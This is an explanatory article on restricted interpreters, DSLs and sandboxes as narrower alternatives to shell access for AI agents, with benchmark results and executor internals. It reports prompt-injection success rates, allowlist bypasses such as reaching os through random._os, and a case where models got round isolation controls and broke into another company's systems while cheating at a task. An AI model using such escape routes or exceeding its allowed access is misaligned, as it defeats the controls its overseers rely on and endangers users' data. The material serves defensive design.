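# Restricted interpreters and domain-specific languages as narrower alternatives to shell access for AI agents

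## What a shell lets an agent do, and what a narrower language withholds

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that carries out the model's output as actions, returns the results and prompts it for the next action. Many agents act through unrestricted Python or a shell, which is a program that runs typed commands on a computer. Either one lets the agent do nearly anything the account it runs under can do. Restricted interpreters and domain-specific languages (DSLs) are narrower alternatives. A restricted interpreter runs only part of a programming language, or runs all of it under checks. A DSL is a small language for one kind of task, such as querying a database, and often can't express anything else. A model can still write programs with either, but those programs can do much less to the underlying machine.

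Long before AI agents existed, programmers used restricted languages to run game scripts, spreadsheet formulas and build files written by people they didn't necessarily trust. With an agent, the untrusted author is a language model, and often nobody reads its code before it runs.

### The loop, and the forms an action can take

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Willison (2025), a software developer, got a shorter definition from an Anthropic employee: "models using tools in a loop".

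The host, which is the application surrounding the model, sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, and if part of it requests an action, the host performs the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop stops when the model returns a final answer or the host reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. The model itself only produces text, and any action, such as reading a file or using a network, happens only because the host treats some of that text as an instruction.

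The format the host accepts therefore determines the agent's action space, the set of things it can do in one step. In a tool call, the model names one function and supplies the arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The host looks up the function and runs it. In a code action, the model writes a whole program and the host runs it. A research system named CodeAct popularized this approach.

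Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, tested tool calls against a code action on a task it calls simple. An agent had to compare London with Paris using three tools, which return a city's coordinates, a temperature and a description of the weather. With tool calls, the job took four rounds with the model, because each batch of results had to go back to the model before the next calls could start. With a code action, the model wrote one script that made all the calls, and the job took two rounds. The time fell from 12.2 seconds to 9.1, apparently in a single run of each.

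Shell access goes much further, letting an agent run any operating-system command with the rights of its account. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have it because software development involves running compilers, test suites and package installers that no one could list in advance. Unrestricted Python gives an agent the same power, since a Python program can start a shell in one line.

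### Ambient authority

Adding a shell matters so much because of how operating systems grant permission. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is the Unix function that opens a file. A program passes it a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Such systems usually attach rights to user accounts rather than to individual programs, so a program that needs one file can read every file its user can. This falls far short of the principle of least privilege, under which each component holds only the rights its task requires.

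An assistant might have two tools: `get_events`, which returns the user's calendar entries for a given day, and `get_weather`, which returns a forecast. Neither can change anything, so a developer reading the list might reasonably conclude that the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

Now the developer adds a third tool, `run_python`, so that the assistant can work out which free afternoons will be dry. It executes whatever the model writes, in the same process as the other two tools. That process holds the calendar access token that `get_events` needs, and any code in the process can read it. If the token also permits writing, the code can delete the user's appointments, even though there is no deletion tool. The code can also open the user's documents, start a shell, or send what it finds to an outside server. None of this requires a flaw in Python. The tool list still accurately describes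 what the model can do through tool calls, but it now barely limits what the agent can do.

The same gap exists in real products such as Claude Code. Anthropic warns in its documentation that restricting the web-fetching tool to certain domains does not stop an agent with shell access from reaching any address with an ordinary download command. Rules against reading a file cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

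Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran a small agent through four scenarios of this kind, ten times each. The agent used GPT-5.1, now an old model, and had five tools, including a shell. On a task that needed only file reading and writing, it used the shell in four of ten runs. In a scenario with secrets in the environment, the secrets leaked in all ten runs. These samples are far too small to estimate a rate. Still, the six runs in which the agent kept to its file tools suggest that a tool list has a useful effect on what a model usually does, though it doesn't enforce a limit.

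Goel also stopped the leaks in all ten runs by removing the secrets from the environment, which required no change of language. A developer can reduce ambient authority directly, for instance by moving the calendar token into a separate process, and should probably do so whatever language the model writes.

Another option is to keep the shell and filter its commands, but a shell offers many ways to write a command with the same effect, and a text filter has to cover them. Anthropic's documentation calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", because a rule meant to limit downloads to one site can miss the same request if its options are in a different order or its address is in a variable. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) cites a worse case in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. In versions before 2.3, commands built into the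 shell bypassed the allowlist (the only commands the agent is permitted to run) even when the list was empty.

### Four places to cut a program's power

A narrower language tackles the effects themselves, and to see where it can do so one needs to know how a program gets from text to effect. Consider one line of Python:

`text = open("notes.txt").read()`

The Python Developer's Guide's *Compiler design* describes the early stages in CPython, the standard implementation of Python. CPython first splits the text into tokens, such as `text`, `=` and `open`. It then parses the tokens into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. For this line, the tree contains an assignment whose right side calls `read` on the result of a call to `open`. CPython turns the tree into a sequence of instructions, optimises it and emits bytecode, a compact list of simple steps such as "look up this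 name" and "call this function". None of these stages opens the file. That happens when the interpreter executes the bytecode and reaches the call to `open`, and the code behind that name requests the file from the operating system.

A designer can intervene at the imports, the syntax, the interpreter or the host functions, and the line above fares differently at each.

An import allowlist names the modules that a program may load. The default list in smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library, has eleven entries, including `math`, `statistics` and `datetime` (Williams, 2025, *Autonomous AI Agents*). An import allowlist alone would let the example line through because the line imports nothing. It uses `open`, which Python supplies to every program as a built-in function.

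A checker can walk a program's syntax tree and reject any form that the checker's author has not permitted, either before anything runs or as each part comes up for execution. It might refuse any call to `open`, or every loop that could run forever. But a Python program can often reach the same function by several routes, and a checker that looks for the name `open` covers only one of them.

An interpreter can withhold a capability by not implementing it. For example, if its table of built-in functions has no entry for `open`, a call to `open` fails, and disguising the call does not help when the interpreter contains no code for opening files. Pydantic took this approach with Monty, a Python interpreter it wrote from scratch. The interpreter is also the natural place to cap running time and memory, which matters because a program without file access can still run forever.

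Restricted code can still call host functions, which the application supplies. A program that can only compute is of little use to an agent, so a host might offer `read_note`, which returns a note from one folder. Such a function runs outside the restriction, with the application's rights. It lets the agent do whatever the function's code allows, which can be more than its author realized.

### Isolation inside the interpreter and outside it

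All four cuts belong to a language-level sandbox, where the interpreter either provides no way to express a forbidden operation or refuses to run it. Operating-system isolation works from outside the interpreter, through a separate process, a container or a virtual machine. The code can attempt any operation, and the surrounding system blocks the forbidden ones. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, distinguishes containers and similar mechanisms, which share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), from virtual machines, which run their own. To escape a virtual machine, an attacker has to break through the virtualisation layer as well.

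Operating-system rules control access to files, processes and network addresses, while a narrower language controls which functions an agent can call. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that Codex keeps the folder with a project's version history read-only, even inside a folder that the agent may write to. That rule is useful and applies to any program in any language. For the calendar assistant, a similar rule could permit connections to the calendar service and block all others. It could not easily permit reading appointments while forbidding their deletion, since both requests go to the same address over the same encrypted connection. A language whose only calendar function is `get_events` lets the assistant read appointments but not delete them.

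They also fail differently, because a serious flaw in a restricted interpreter that runs inside the host's process may expose everything that process can reach. Williams therefore calls containers or remote execution essential in production, even for code that already runs under smolagents' checks. Pydantic titled its case for its own product, Monty, "you probably don't need a full sandbox". It argues that starting with a complete machine and locking it down is "working backwards". That seems right for similar designs as well as for Monty, but Pydantic says little about what happens if the interpreter has a bug. A developer can also run a restricted interpreter inside a container.

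Outside isolation has gaps too, mostly because people do not turn it on or because it covers less than they think. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code is off by default. When on, it contains shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's file tools or any local servers that supply extra tools. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, and Prasakis treats the figure as anecdotal.

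In either kind of sandbox, restricted code escapes when it gains a power that the restriction's designer meant to withhold. For example, code in the calendar assistant has escaped if it opens `notes.txt` when no host function allows that. Emptying the calendar with a `delete_event` function that the developer supplied is not an escape, but the user still loses the appointments. Even an interpreter that nobody has ever escaped from can allow this kind of loss.

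### Mistakes, injected instructions and a model's own aims

How strong a restriction has to be depends on what produces the bad code. The mildest cause is a mistake. In Goel's threat model, agents are "benign but fallible" and may misread a request or use a more powerful tool than the job needs. Even a leaky restriction helps a lot against such mistakes, because escaping a restricted interpreter usually takes an odd, deliberate construction that an agent is unlikely to write by accident.

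Prompt injection is harder to defend against than mistakes. An outsider plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a code repository, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* attributes the problem to models receiving the user's instructions and the outsider's content as a single stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between them. In Goel's test the agent obeyed planted instructions in nine runs out of ten, and filtering the content only reduced that to five. The attacker may be an expert who has studied the interpreter for weeks and puts a finished escape into the planted text for the model to copy, so a restriction that is adequate against mistakes may not stop them.

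The remaining case is a model that pursues its own aims, or pursues its assigned aim by means that nobody sanctioned. During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got round isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Whether to call this "rogue" is disputed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), thinks the word doesn't fit because the agent had a task and cheated at it. The dispute changes little for the designer of an interpreter, because either way the model may search for flaws in the sandbox itself, try again after each failure, and find flaws that no human has yet reported.

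Prasakis concludes that the cause doesn't matter and that a designer should treat the agent as an adversary throughout. That is the safe assumption for a virtual machine around a coding agent. It may be stricter than necessary for a spreadsheet assistant that reads only its owner's figures, where mistakes are the main worry and a heavier sandbox has its own drawbacks.

Anyone choosing a narrower language therefore needs to find out whether its restrictions hold against the kind of code it will actually run, with the host functions it will actually have, and how much useful work the agent can no longer do. Goel's experiment offers very weak early evidence on the second question. Restricting the agent's tools on the file task ended the needless shell use, and the number of completed runs fell from seven in ten to six, a difference that could easily be chance.

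## Code as the agent's action format: CodeAct and what it gained

Until 2024, most agents acted through JSON tool calls or short text commands in a fixed format. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing both with Python programs, an approach they called CodeAct, and tested it on 17 models. Code clearly outperformed the other formats on multi-step tasks, at least with the stronger models. The agents wrote ordinary Python, so the results don't show how much of the gain a narrower language would keep.

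### The loop, step by step

Each turn starts with an observation, which is either a message from the user or the result of the agent's previous action. The model may reason about it in text first. It then writes either a reply to the user or a program, which it puts between two tags so that the host can tell code from prose. The host runs the program in an interactive Python session, similar to a Jupyter notebook, and whatever the program prints becomes the next observation. If the program fails, Python produces a traceback, an error report that gives the failing line and the kind of error, and the model uses it to write a corrected program.

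The session keeps its variables from one turn to the next, so a later program can reuse what an earlier one computed. Pydantic found in its own testing that models strongly assume variables will persist.

Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant which afternoons next week are free and dry. The model writes a loop over seven days that calls `get_events` and `get_weather` for each day and keeps the days that pass both checks. It guesses that the forecast field is named `rain`, but the name is `precipitation`, so Python stops with an error that names the missing field. The model prints one forecast to see its fields, fixes the loop and gets its list. With JSON calls, all fourteen results would have entered the conversation, and the model would have had to compare them itself.

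A program can also run without errors and print a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues included an example of this in the prompts they used to generate training data. The model's first program for a puzzle about moves on a grid prints 8 for a sample whose answer is −1. The model then identifies the missing check for whether the target is within reach, adds it and runs the program again.

### Single calls and long tasks

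Wang and colleagues wanted to separate two possible advantages of code over JSON. Models might write code more reliably because their training data contains a lot of it, and code has loops, conditions and variables, which JSON lacks.

One CodeAct experiment tested familiarity alone by asking for exactly one call per problem, using problems from API-Bank, an existing tool-use benchmark. To add a meeting to a calendar, for example, a model had to write a Python function call, a JSON object or a line of text, depending on the format being tested, with the same name and arguments in each. A call counted as correct if running it gave the right output. Code scored best with 8 of the 17 models. JSON did badly with the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and reasonably well with the closed ones, perhaps because the closed models' developers had trained them on it. If so,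 code's advantage from familiarity shrinks as developers train more models on JSON tool calls.

For long tasks they built their own benchmark, M3ToolEval. It has 82 problems in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. Each field has its own hand-made tools, and most problems need several calls to several of them. The models got no worked examples. On each turn a model could act or propose an answer, and it had ten turns to match the correct answer exactly. The table gives the success rates of seven of the models, with the average number of turns in brackets:

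| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 74.4% (5.5) | 52.4% (7.6) | 53.7% (7.7) |
| gpt-4-0613 | 67.1% (6.6) | 56.1% (7.6) | 45.1% (8.0) |
| claude-2 | 54.9% (7.2) | 39.0% (8.3) | 29.3% (8.5) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 51.2% (7.0) | 26.8% (8.8) | 20.7% (9.2) |
| claude-instant-1 | 20.7% (8.8) | 31.7% (8.6) | 24.4% (8.9) |
| lemur-70b-chat-v1 | 13.4% (9.1) | 15.9% (9.3) | 12.2% (9.4) |
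| Llama-2-70b-chat | 11.0% (9.1) | 3.7% (9.8) | 3.7% (9.8) |

The best model solved 61 of the 82 problems with code and 44 with text, its next best format. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models and needed the fewest turns for 12 as well. The success count slightly overstates code's advantage because it includes two models for which all three formats tied, one of them at zero. Most of the open-weight models solved almost nothing in any format, so the evidence for a large gain comes from a few closed models.

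The prompts also favored code. The JSON and text instructions limited the model to one tool at a time, whereas the code instructions encouraged loops. Part of the gap in the number of turns came from this one-tool limit, which often no longer applies because current models can request several tool calls in one turn.

The interpreter was ordinary Python, and an example system prompt from Wang and colleagues allows the model to install packages from the internet. But the well-known packages in the paper appear outside the main comparison. A model that the team fine-tuned uses Pandas (for tables), scikit-learn (for machine learning) and Matplotlib (for charts) in a demonstration, and had SymPy (for algebra) in its training data. The sample prompt for M3ToolEval offers only the benchmark's own functions, such as `click_url` and `calculator`, and mentions loops and if-statements but no packages.

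Control flow therefore probably produced most of the measured gain, which is encouraging for restricted languages. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues did not run the benchmark in a restricted interpreter or count how many of the models' programs would have worked in one.

### Code mode and programmatic tool calling

In September 2025, Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* described a commercial version of this idea from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The product builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent connect to outside tools and read their descriptions. Cloudflare's software translates those descriptions into an interface in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type annotations. The model gets a single tool, which runs code that calls this interface.

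The code runs in an isolate, a lightweight JavaScript runtime, with internet access switched off. It can reach the outside world only by calling the connected tools, and the host keeps the access tokens.

Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than tool calls because they were trained on real code from millions of projects, but only on contrived examples of tool calls. They gave no measurements. Developers can always produce more training examples of tool calls, and some closed models already handled JSON well in 2024, which weakens the argument.

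Anthropic calls its version programmatic tool calling. The model writes Python, which runs in a container. When the program calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's application returns the result to the program instead of to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297, and that scores on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, rose from 46.5% to 51.2%.

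Anthropic's newer figures are more mixed. According to its current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without changing accuracy. On web research benchmarks, performance improved by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%. Each turn in that benchmark involves only one or two sequential calls, so a script has little to combine.

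Anthropic and Cloudflare have reported much larger reductions in token use, mostly from no longer loading every tool's description at the start. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example in which usage falls from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Carey's *Code Mode*, a second Cloudflare post with the same title, reports a fall from 1.17 million tokens to about 1,000 for an interface with more than 2,500 operations. An agent that makes ordinary JSON calls can get much of the same benefit by searching a tool catalogue. In one set-up, Anthropic cut the starting load this way from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

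### Independent tests on newer models

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON as the format for tool calls, testing 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 problems from the function-calling benchmark BFCL v4. Code matched or beat JSON with 11 of the models, scoring about four points higher on average. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 20 to 27 points lower than JSON, which pulled its average across all 14 models slightly below JSON's (77.0% against 78.6%).

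Those three models wrote a literal `\n` instead of a line break, so any script longer than one line failed. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on which generation a model belongs to. That explains only part of the pattern, because GPT-5.4-mini is newer than several of the models that didn't have this problem.

Code had its clearest advantage when a task needed many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 issued up to 70 JSON calls in one turn without missing any, began to drop some at 72 and failed every trial at 100. With code, it handled 100. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 in either format, so the limit depends on the model rather than on JSON itself. Code used more tokens than JSON until a task needed about 26 calls.

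The tools in this benchmark only echo their arguments, so no script could filter or combine real results. The format seems to matter even less on programming tasks. Patel and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that restricting coding agents to code changed pass rates by less than three points.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used tools that do return data. Rai, an independent researcher, built a simulated company with 42 tools for things like billing, logs and calendars, and fixed the analysis plan before the main runs. Three open-weight models each attempted 119 tasks. The models saw every tool's description when they called tools with JSON, but searched for the tools they needed when they wrote code. Rai later repeated the code runs without telling the models the form of each tool's results.

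| Model | Success with JSON | Success with code | Code, result formats withheld | Tokens per task, JSON → code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 → 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 → 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 → 7,553 |

Gemma's small gain in success could be due to chance. The token savings are large for all three models, but part of the savings comes from searching for tools instead of loading them all. In another pair of runs, a small model picked out the relevant tools beforehand for both formats. Code still raised Qwen's success from 82.4% to 98.3% and cut its tokens from about 15,100 to 5,700, so most of code's advantage remained.

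Withholding the result formats made Gemma and Nemotron perform worse with code than with JSON. With JSON calls, a model receives each result before it generates the next step, but a script must name the fields it will read before it runs. Those names can be wrong, as in the calendar assistant's mistake over `rain` and `precipitation`. Qwen mostly worked without the formats, but the two weaker models often did not. A developer who offers functions to a restricted interpreter should therefore describe what they return as well as what they accept.

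Rai's 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, and the simulated tools return results instantly. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compares the two approaches on MCP-Bench, which uses 28 real servers. According to Rai's summary, the paper reports savings in tokens and time but also a larger attack surface.

### London and Paris again

Pydantic's weather comparison gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three tools that it had to call in order, because the temperature tool needs the coordinates and the description tool needs the temperature. The temperatures came from a demonstration server rather than a weather service, but this does not affect the number of calls.

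With tool calls, the model used one round for each of the three steps in the chain, asking about both cities at once, and a fourth to write the answer. Pydantic notes that many models make only one call at a time, which would take seven rounds.

With a code action, the model wrote one script that fetched both sets of coordinates using `asyncio.gather`, a standard Python function that starts several calls together and waits for all of them. The script stored the results in variables, passed them to the temperature tool and did the same for the descriptions. It returned everything in one small dictionary, and the model wrote its answer in the second round.

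| | Tool calls | Code action |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with the model | 4 | 2 |
| Time | 12.2 s | 9.1 s |
| Input tokens | 4,100 | 3,300 |
| Output tokens | 480 | 493 |
| Cost | $0.019 | $0.017 |

Halving the rounds saved a quarter of the time but only about a tenth of the cost. Input tokens fell because each round resends the conversation so far to the model. Output tokens rose slightly because the script was about as long as the six separate calls. The script also kept little data out of the conversation, since each tool returns only a number or two or a short phrase. Pydantic calls the saving "relatively modest" and expects larger savings on complex tasks. By Anthropic's and Rai's figures, that is right for tasks with many calls or large results, but not for tasks that are merely long.

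### Which parts of the gain need a full language

The weather script ran in Monty, Pydantic's restricted interpreter, but Wang, Patel and Rai all ran ordinary Python, and Anthropic's container also accepts shell commands. Their results can still help in choosing a narrower language if we consider separately each thing that code gave the agent: control flow and variables, a place to keep data outside the model's context, software libraries, and access to the operating system.

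Control flow and variables account for the fewer rounds in the weather example, for Claude Sonnet 5's hundred calls and probably for most of the gain on M3ToolEval. These features need little more than assignments, conditions, loops and function calls, which a restricted language can easily offer. No language helps much when the model has to interpret one call's result before making the next. If the calendar assistant must judge whether an invitation clashes with the user's plans, a script can fetch the invitation, but its text still has to go back to the model.

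The saving from keeping data out of the context can be much larger. Anthropic gives the example of finding which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget, where each employee's record has 50 to 100 expense lines. With tool calls, the model reads every line and adds up the totals. A script can instead do the sums and return only two or three names to the model. The script needs lists, dictionaries, arithmetic and enough memory, but no files, network access or outside packages.

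Cloudflare's isolates are good evidence for this, because they run full JavaScript with no file system and with outside requests disabled by default. In Carey's example, a model searches the description of Cloudflare's interface with a few lines of code and gets back ten relevant operations out of more than 2,500. Handling data in code can also keep private details from the model. Anthropic describes a script that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet to a sales database, while the model receives only placeholders. However, the model doesn't receive anything its script discards, so a badly written filter may go undetected.

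Libraries such as Pandas and scikit-learn are harder to replace because they rely on compiled machine code, which a small interpreter generally cannot load. The host can provide some library functions itself. Pydantic did this for an agent that collects prices from AI companies' websites. The pages were too long for the model to read, so the host supplied a function that parses a page with Beautiful Soup, a Python library, and the model's script searched the result. This works well for one library and a known task, but someone has to write and maintain each wrapper. An analyst's agent that might need any of a hundred Pandas operations is better off with Pandas itself. None of these experiments measured how much libraries add, and Wang and colleagues showed only that a model could use them.

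An agent with operating-system access can run the compilers and test suites that coding agents need, and it can save files for later. Anthropic suggests that agents save unfinished work to disk, along with functions they have written and may reuse. A host function that stores named notes could hold the unfinished work without exposing the rest of the disk. It could not replace the compiler or the test suite, so a coding agent loses far more than the calendar assistant does when it moves to a restricted language.

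## Checking ordinary Python: import allowlists and guard hooks

If an agent needs only control flow, some data handling and a few host functions, its developer can keep Python, which models write fluently, instead of adopting a new language. The developer then puts checks between the model's program and the computer. LocalPythonExecutor, the default code runner in Hugging Face's agent library smolagents, works through the program's syntax tree and executes each step itself, checking as it goes. RestrictedPython, an older library from the Zope web-development project, rewrites the program so that sensitive operations pass through functions the application supplies, then lets Python run the result.

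Both tools leave CPython and its objects in place. A list in a checked program is an ordinary Python list, and a call to `statistics.mean` runs the same code as in any other program. This keeps the tools small and compatible with existing libraries, but their developers have to find and close every route from a harmless object to a dangerous one. Python once included a restricted mode, which its developers later withdrew, and a well-known attempt to build a replacement ended with its author calling the idea broken by design.

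### Five lines through LocalPythonExecutor

Hugging Face's 2025 tutorial *Secure code execution* explains that the executor parses the model's program into a syntax tree and evaluates the tree one operation at a time. The executor supports only the kinds of operation its developers wrote code for, such as assignments, loops and function calls, and raises an error for any other kind. It also checks every import against an allowlist.

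Suppose the calendar assistant writes these five lines:

```python
import statistics
rain = [get_weather(day)["precipitation"] for day in ["Mon", "Tue", "Wed"]]
print(statistics.mean(rain))
import os
print(os.listdir("."))
```

The executor first gives the whole text to Python's own parser. If the model had written a shell command by mistake, the parser would report a syntax error and nothing would run. These lines are valid Python, so the executor gets a tree with five statements and starts on the first.

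Line 1 imports `statistics`. The executor finds the name on its allowlist, loads the real module and stores it in its own table of variables.

Line 2 builds a list. For each day, the executor looks up the name `get_weather`, calls the host function that the developer registered as a tool under that name, and takes the `precipitation` entry from the result.

In line 3, the executor fetches `mean` from the module, checks that the value isn't a function or module it treats as dangerous, and calls it. CPython runs `mean` in the ordinary way, as trusted code, so the executor doesn't step through its operations. The printed average goes into a buffer for the host to pass on to the model.

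Line 4 fails because `os`, the module for files and other operating-system services, is not on the list. The executor stops with an error that shows the line and the modules the program may import. Line 5, which would have listed the files in the current folder, never runs. The model receives the error and can try again without `os`.

By then the first three lines have taken effect. That does no harm here, but if line 2 had sent invitations, the guests would have them before the executor detected a problem.

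A checker can avoid this by scanning the whole tree first. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines and checks programs this way. It rejects any program whose tree contains a `while` loop, a `with` block, a class, a lambda (a small unnamed function) or a few other forms. It allows only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics` to be imported. The ban on `while` rules out the most obvious endless loop, but a function can still call itself, and the agent relies on a timer to stop programs that run too long. The stricter grammar also has a drawback, since Python programmers routinely use lambdas to sort a list by one field, and models have learned to do the same.

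### Checking results as well as names

An import allowlist is weaker than it looks because Python modules hold references to other modules. The standard `random` module, for instance, imports `os` as `_os`, so a program allowed to import `random` can reach `os` through `random._os` without importing it.

An early 2025 version of Hugging Face's tutorial describes an executor that checked names and refused submodules that matched a list of dangerous patterns. A later release checks values instead. According to Hugging Face's *New smolagents update*, the executor inspects the result of every evaluation, allows basic types such as numbers, strings and lists, and blocks dangerous functions and modules such as `os.system`, `exec` and `subprocess`. If a program reaches `os` through `random`, the executor stops, whatever name the program used for the module.

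The check on results is an improvement, but it blocks only the dangerous values it lists, so a forgotten entry lets one through. This differs from the rest of the executor, which allows only listed imports and operations and where an omission just breaks a legitimate program.

It also applies only to values returned to the executor, so it doesn't cover what `statistics.mean` or a host function does internally. That is tolerable for the eleven default modules, which mostly calculate, handle text and dates, or generate random numbers. The `stat` module interprets file status codes that another function has fetched and doesn't inspect files itself.

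Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference for version 1.26.0, lists four settings:

| Setting | Effect | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `additional_authorized_imports` | adds modules to the import list | required, but may be empty |
| `additional_functions` | adds Python functions that the program may call | none |
| `timeout_seconds` | limits the running time | 30 seconds |
| `max_print_outputs_length` | limits the printed output | 50,000 characters |

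The executor also keeps its variables from one run to the next, as CodeAct's interactive session does, and accepts an agent's tools as functions. Meta's *Local Python Executor (enhanced)*, a wrapper around the executor, registers helper functions so that a program can report its own errors in more detail.

Besides enforcing a time limit, the executor counts operations. In Hugging Face's example, it stops an empty `while` loop after a million iterations. The count is only a rough guide to the work involved, because a call to a compiled function looks like a single step whether it takes a microsecond or an hour. At least in principle, the time limit stops the long calls.

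None of the four settings limits memory or disk space. Hugging Face illustrates the gap with Pillow, an image library. If a developer authorizes it, a model could save image after image until the disk is full, and a loop of 10,000 saves stays well below the cap on operations. (The sample code would in fact overwrite one file 10,000 times, because somebody left out the letter that makes Python fill in the file number. The danger it describes is real enough.)

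### Why widening the import list is risky

Developers soon need more than the eleven modules, and the easy way to add others is to list their package names in `additional_authorized_imports`. The executor then loads those packages into the host's process, where their code runs with the host's full rights.

Some packages are obviously unsafe to add to the allowlist. `subprocess` starts other programs, and `requests` sends data to any address the process can reach. The executor doesn't filter those requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government agency's database, records this as a vulnerability, though authorizing `requests` seems to mean allowing unfiltered requests.

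Williams, who works for the security company NCC Group, is more worried about packages that seem harmless. Hugging Face's own course on agents, which has more than 100,000 people enrolled, includes an example that authorizes `json`, `pandas`, `numpy` and three mapping and charting packages without a warning. Data scientists use `pandas` and `numpy` for calculation, but both can also read and write files. Williams doesn't explain why `json` is a problem, and its main functions only accept text or a file that is already open. The problem is presumably what the module itself imports, as with `random`.

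Williams tested the course's list by asking a small agent to read and create files using only those packages. The agent did both, though not every time. The test script was set to use GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, so the failures probably came more from the model's coding than from the executor's restrictions. An agent that can write files may be able to overwrite the application's source code. The application would then run the agent's code with full rights the next time it loaded that file.

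Williams therefore recommends leaving the default list alone. In this view, a model's throwaway programs should call tools and other agents, do arithmetic, handle text and control the order of steps. For anything that touches a database, a network or a disk, the developer should write a specific tool with its own limits. For example, instead of `pandas` and a folder of files, the calendar assistant could have a function that returns a table of rainfall figures.

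That advice is hard to follow for an analyst's agent that needs `pandas` itself. Once `pandas` is on the allowlist, the executor no longer keeps the agent away from files, so a developer who needs that protection has to get it from a container or a remote machine.

An early version of Hugging Face's tutorial also used this setting to install packages on a remote machine. It told users of E2B, a cloud sandbox, to put everything their tools needed in `additional_authorized_imports` so that the sandbox would install it. A long list does little harm there, because the packages can reach only the sandbox. If the developer later switches the agent to local execution without changing the list, the list gives the agent access to the host's files.

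### From "first layer of security" to "not a security sandbox"

Hugging Face has changed how it describes the executor's purpose. In the 2025 tutorial, it called the executor "a first layer of security" but warned that it was "certainly not watertight" and that only isolation from the local machine would be secure. Hugging Face had used the executor for many tasks without seeing any damage.

The tutorial also played down the chance of an attack, arguing that targeted malicious code would "require a supply chain attack", meaning that somebody had tampered with the model. Yet earlier on the same page it listed prompt injection and hostile users of public agents among the sources of malicious code, and neither requires a tampered model. The record of undamaged machines is reassuring about a model's mistakes, but it is weak evidence of safety against attackers, who may not have tried.

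By May 2026, two parts of the documentation contradicted each other. Hugging Face's reference for version 1.25.0 still described the executor's limits on imports and built-in functions as "making it suitable for running untrusted code", but *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), the introduction to the same version, said that the executor "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". The reference for version 1.26.0 resolved the contradiction by stating, "It is not a security sandbox".

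As far as the documentation shows, only the wording changed, and the executor did not get weaker. Hugging Face withdrew the suggestion that the local checks might be enough by themselves against hostile code. Its practical advice changed little, since it had recommended a container or a remote service for serious use all along. Roucher lists three cloud services, Docker containers, and a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format that runs inside its own sandbox. The reference for version 1.26.0 no longer includes the WebAssembly option. A developer whose agent reads only trusted text may still need little more than the protection against mistakes that the local checks provide.

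### How RestrictedPython rewrites a program

Unlike LocalPythonExecutor, which replaces the part of Python that runs a program, RestrictedPython changes the program itself. An application calls `compile_restricted` where it would normally call Python's `compile`. The function parses the source, rejects forms outside its subset of Python, rewrites some of the forms it allows, and produces ordinary bytecode. The application then runs that bytecode with Python's `exec`.

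Suppose an application gives a program an `event` object and a list of `tags`, and the program contains this line:

```python
event.title = event.title + tags[0]
```

After rewriting, it looks roughly like this:

```python
_write_(event).title = _getattr_(event, "title") + _getitem_(tags, 0)
```

The three names with underscores are guard functions, or guard hooks, which the application supplies. Python evaluates the right side first. `_getattr_` receives the event and the name `"title"`, and either returns the title or raises an exception. `_getitem_` does the same for the first tag. Python then joins the two strings and passes the event to `_write_`, which returns the event if the program may change it and otherwise raises an exception. The title changes only after `_write_` returns the event. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* gives a similar example, with the caveat that the real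 output only "sort of" looks like this.

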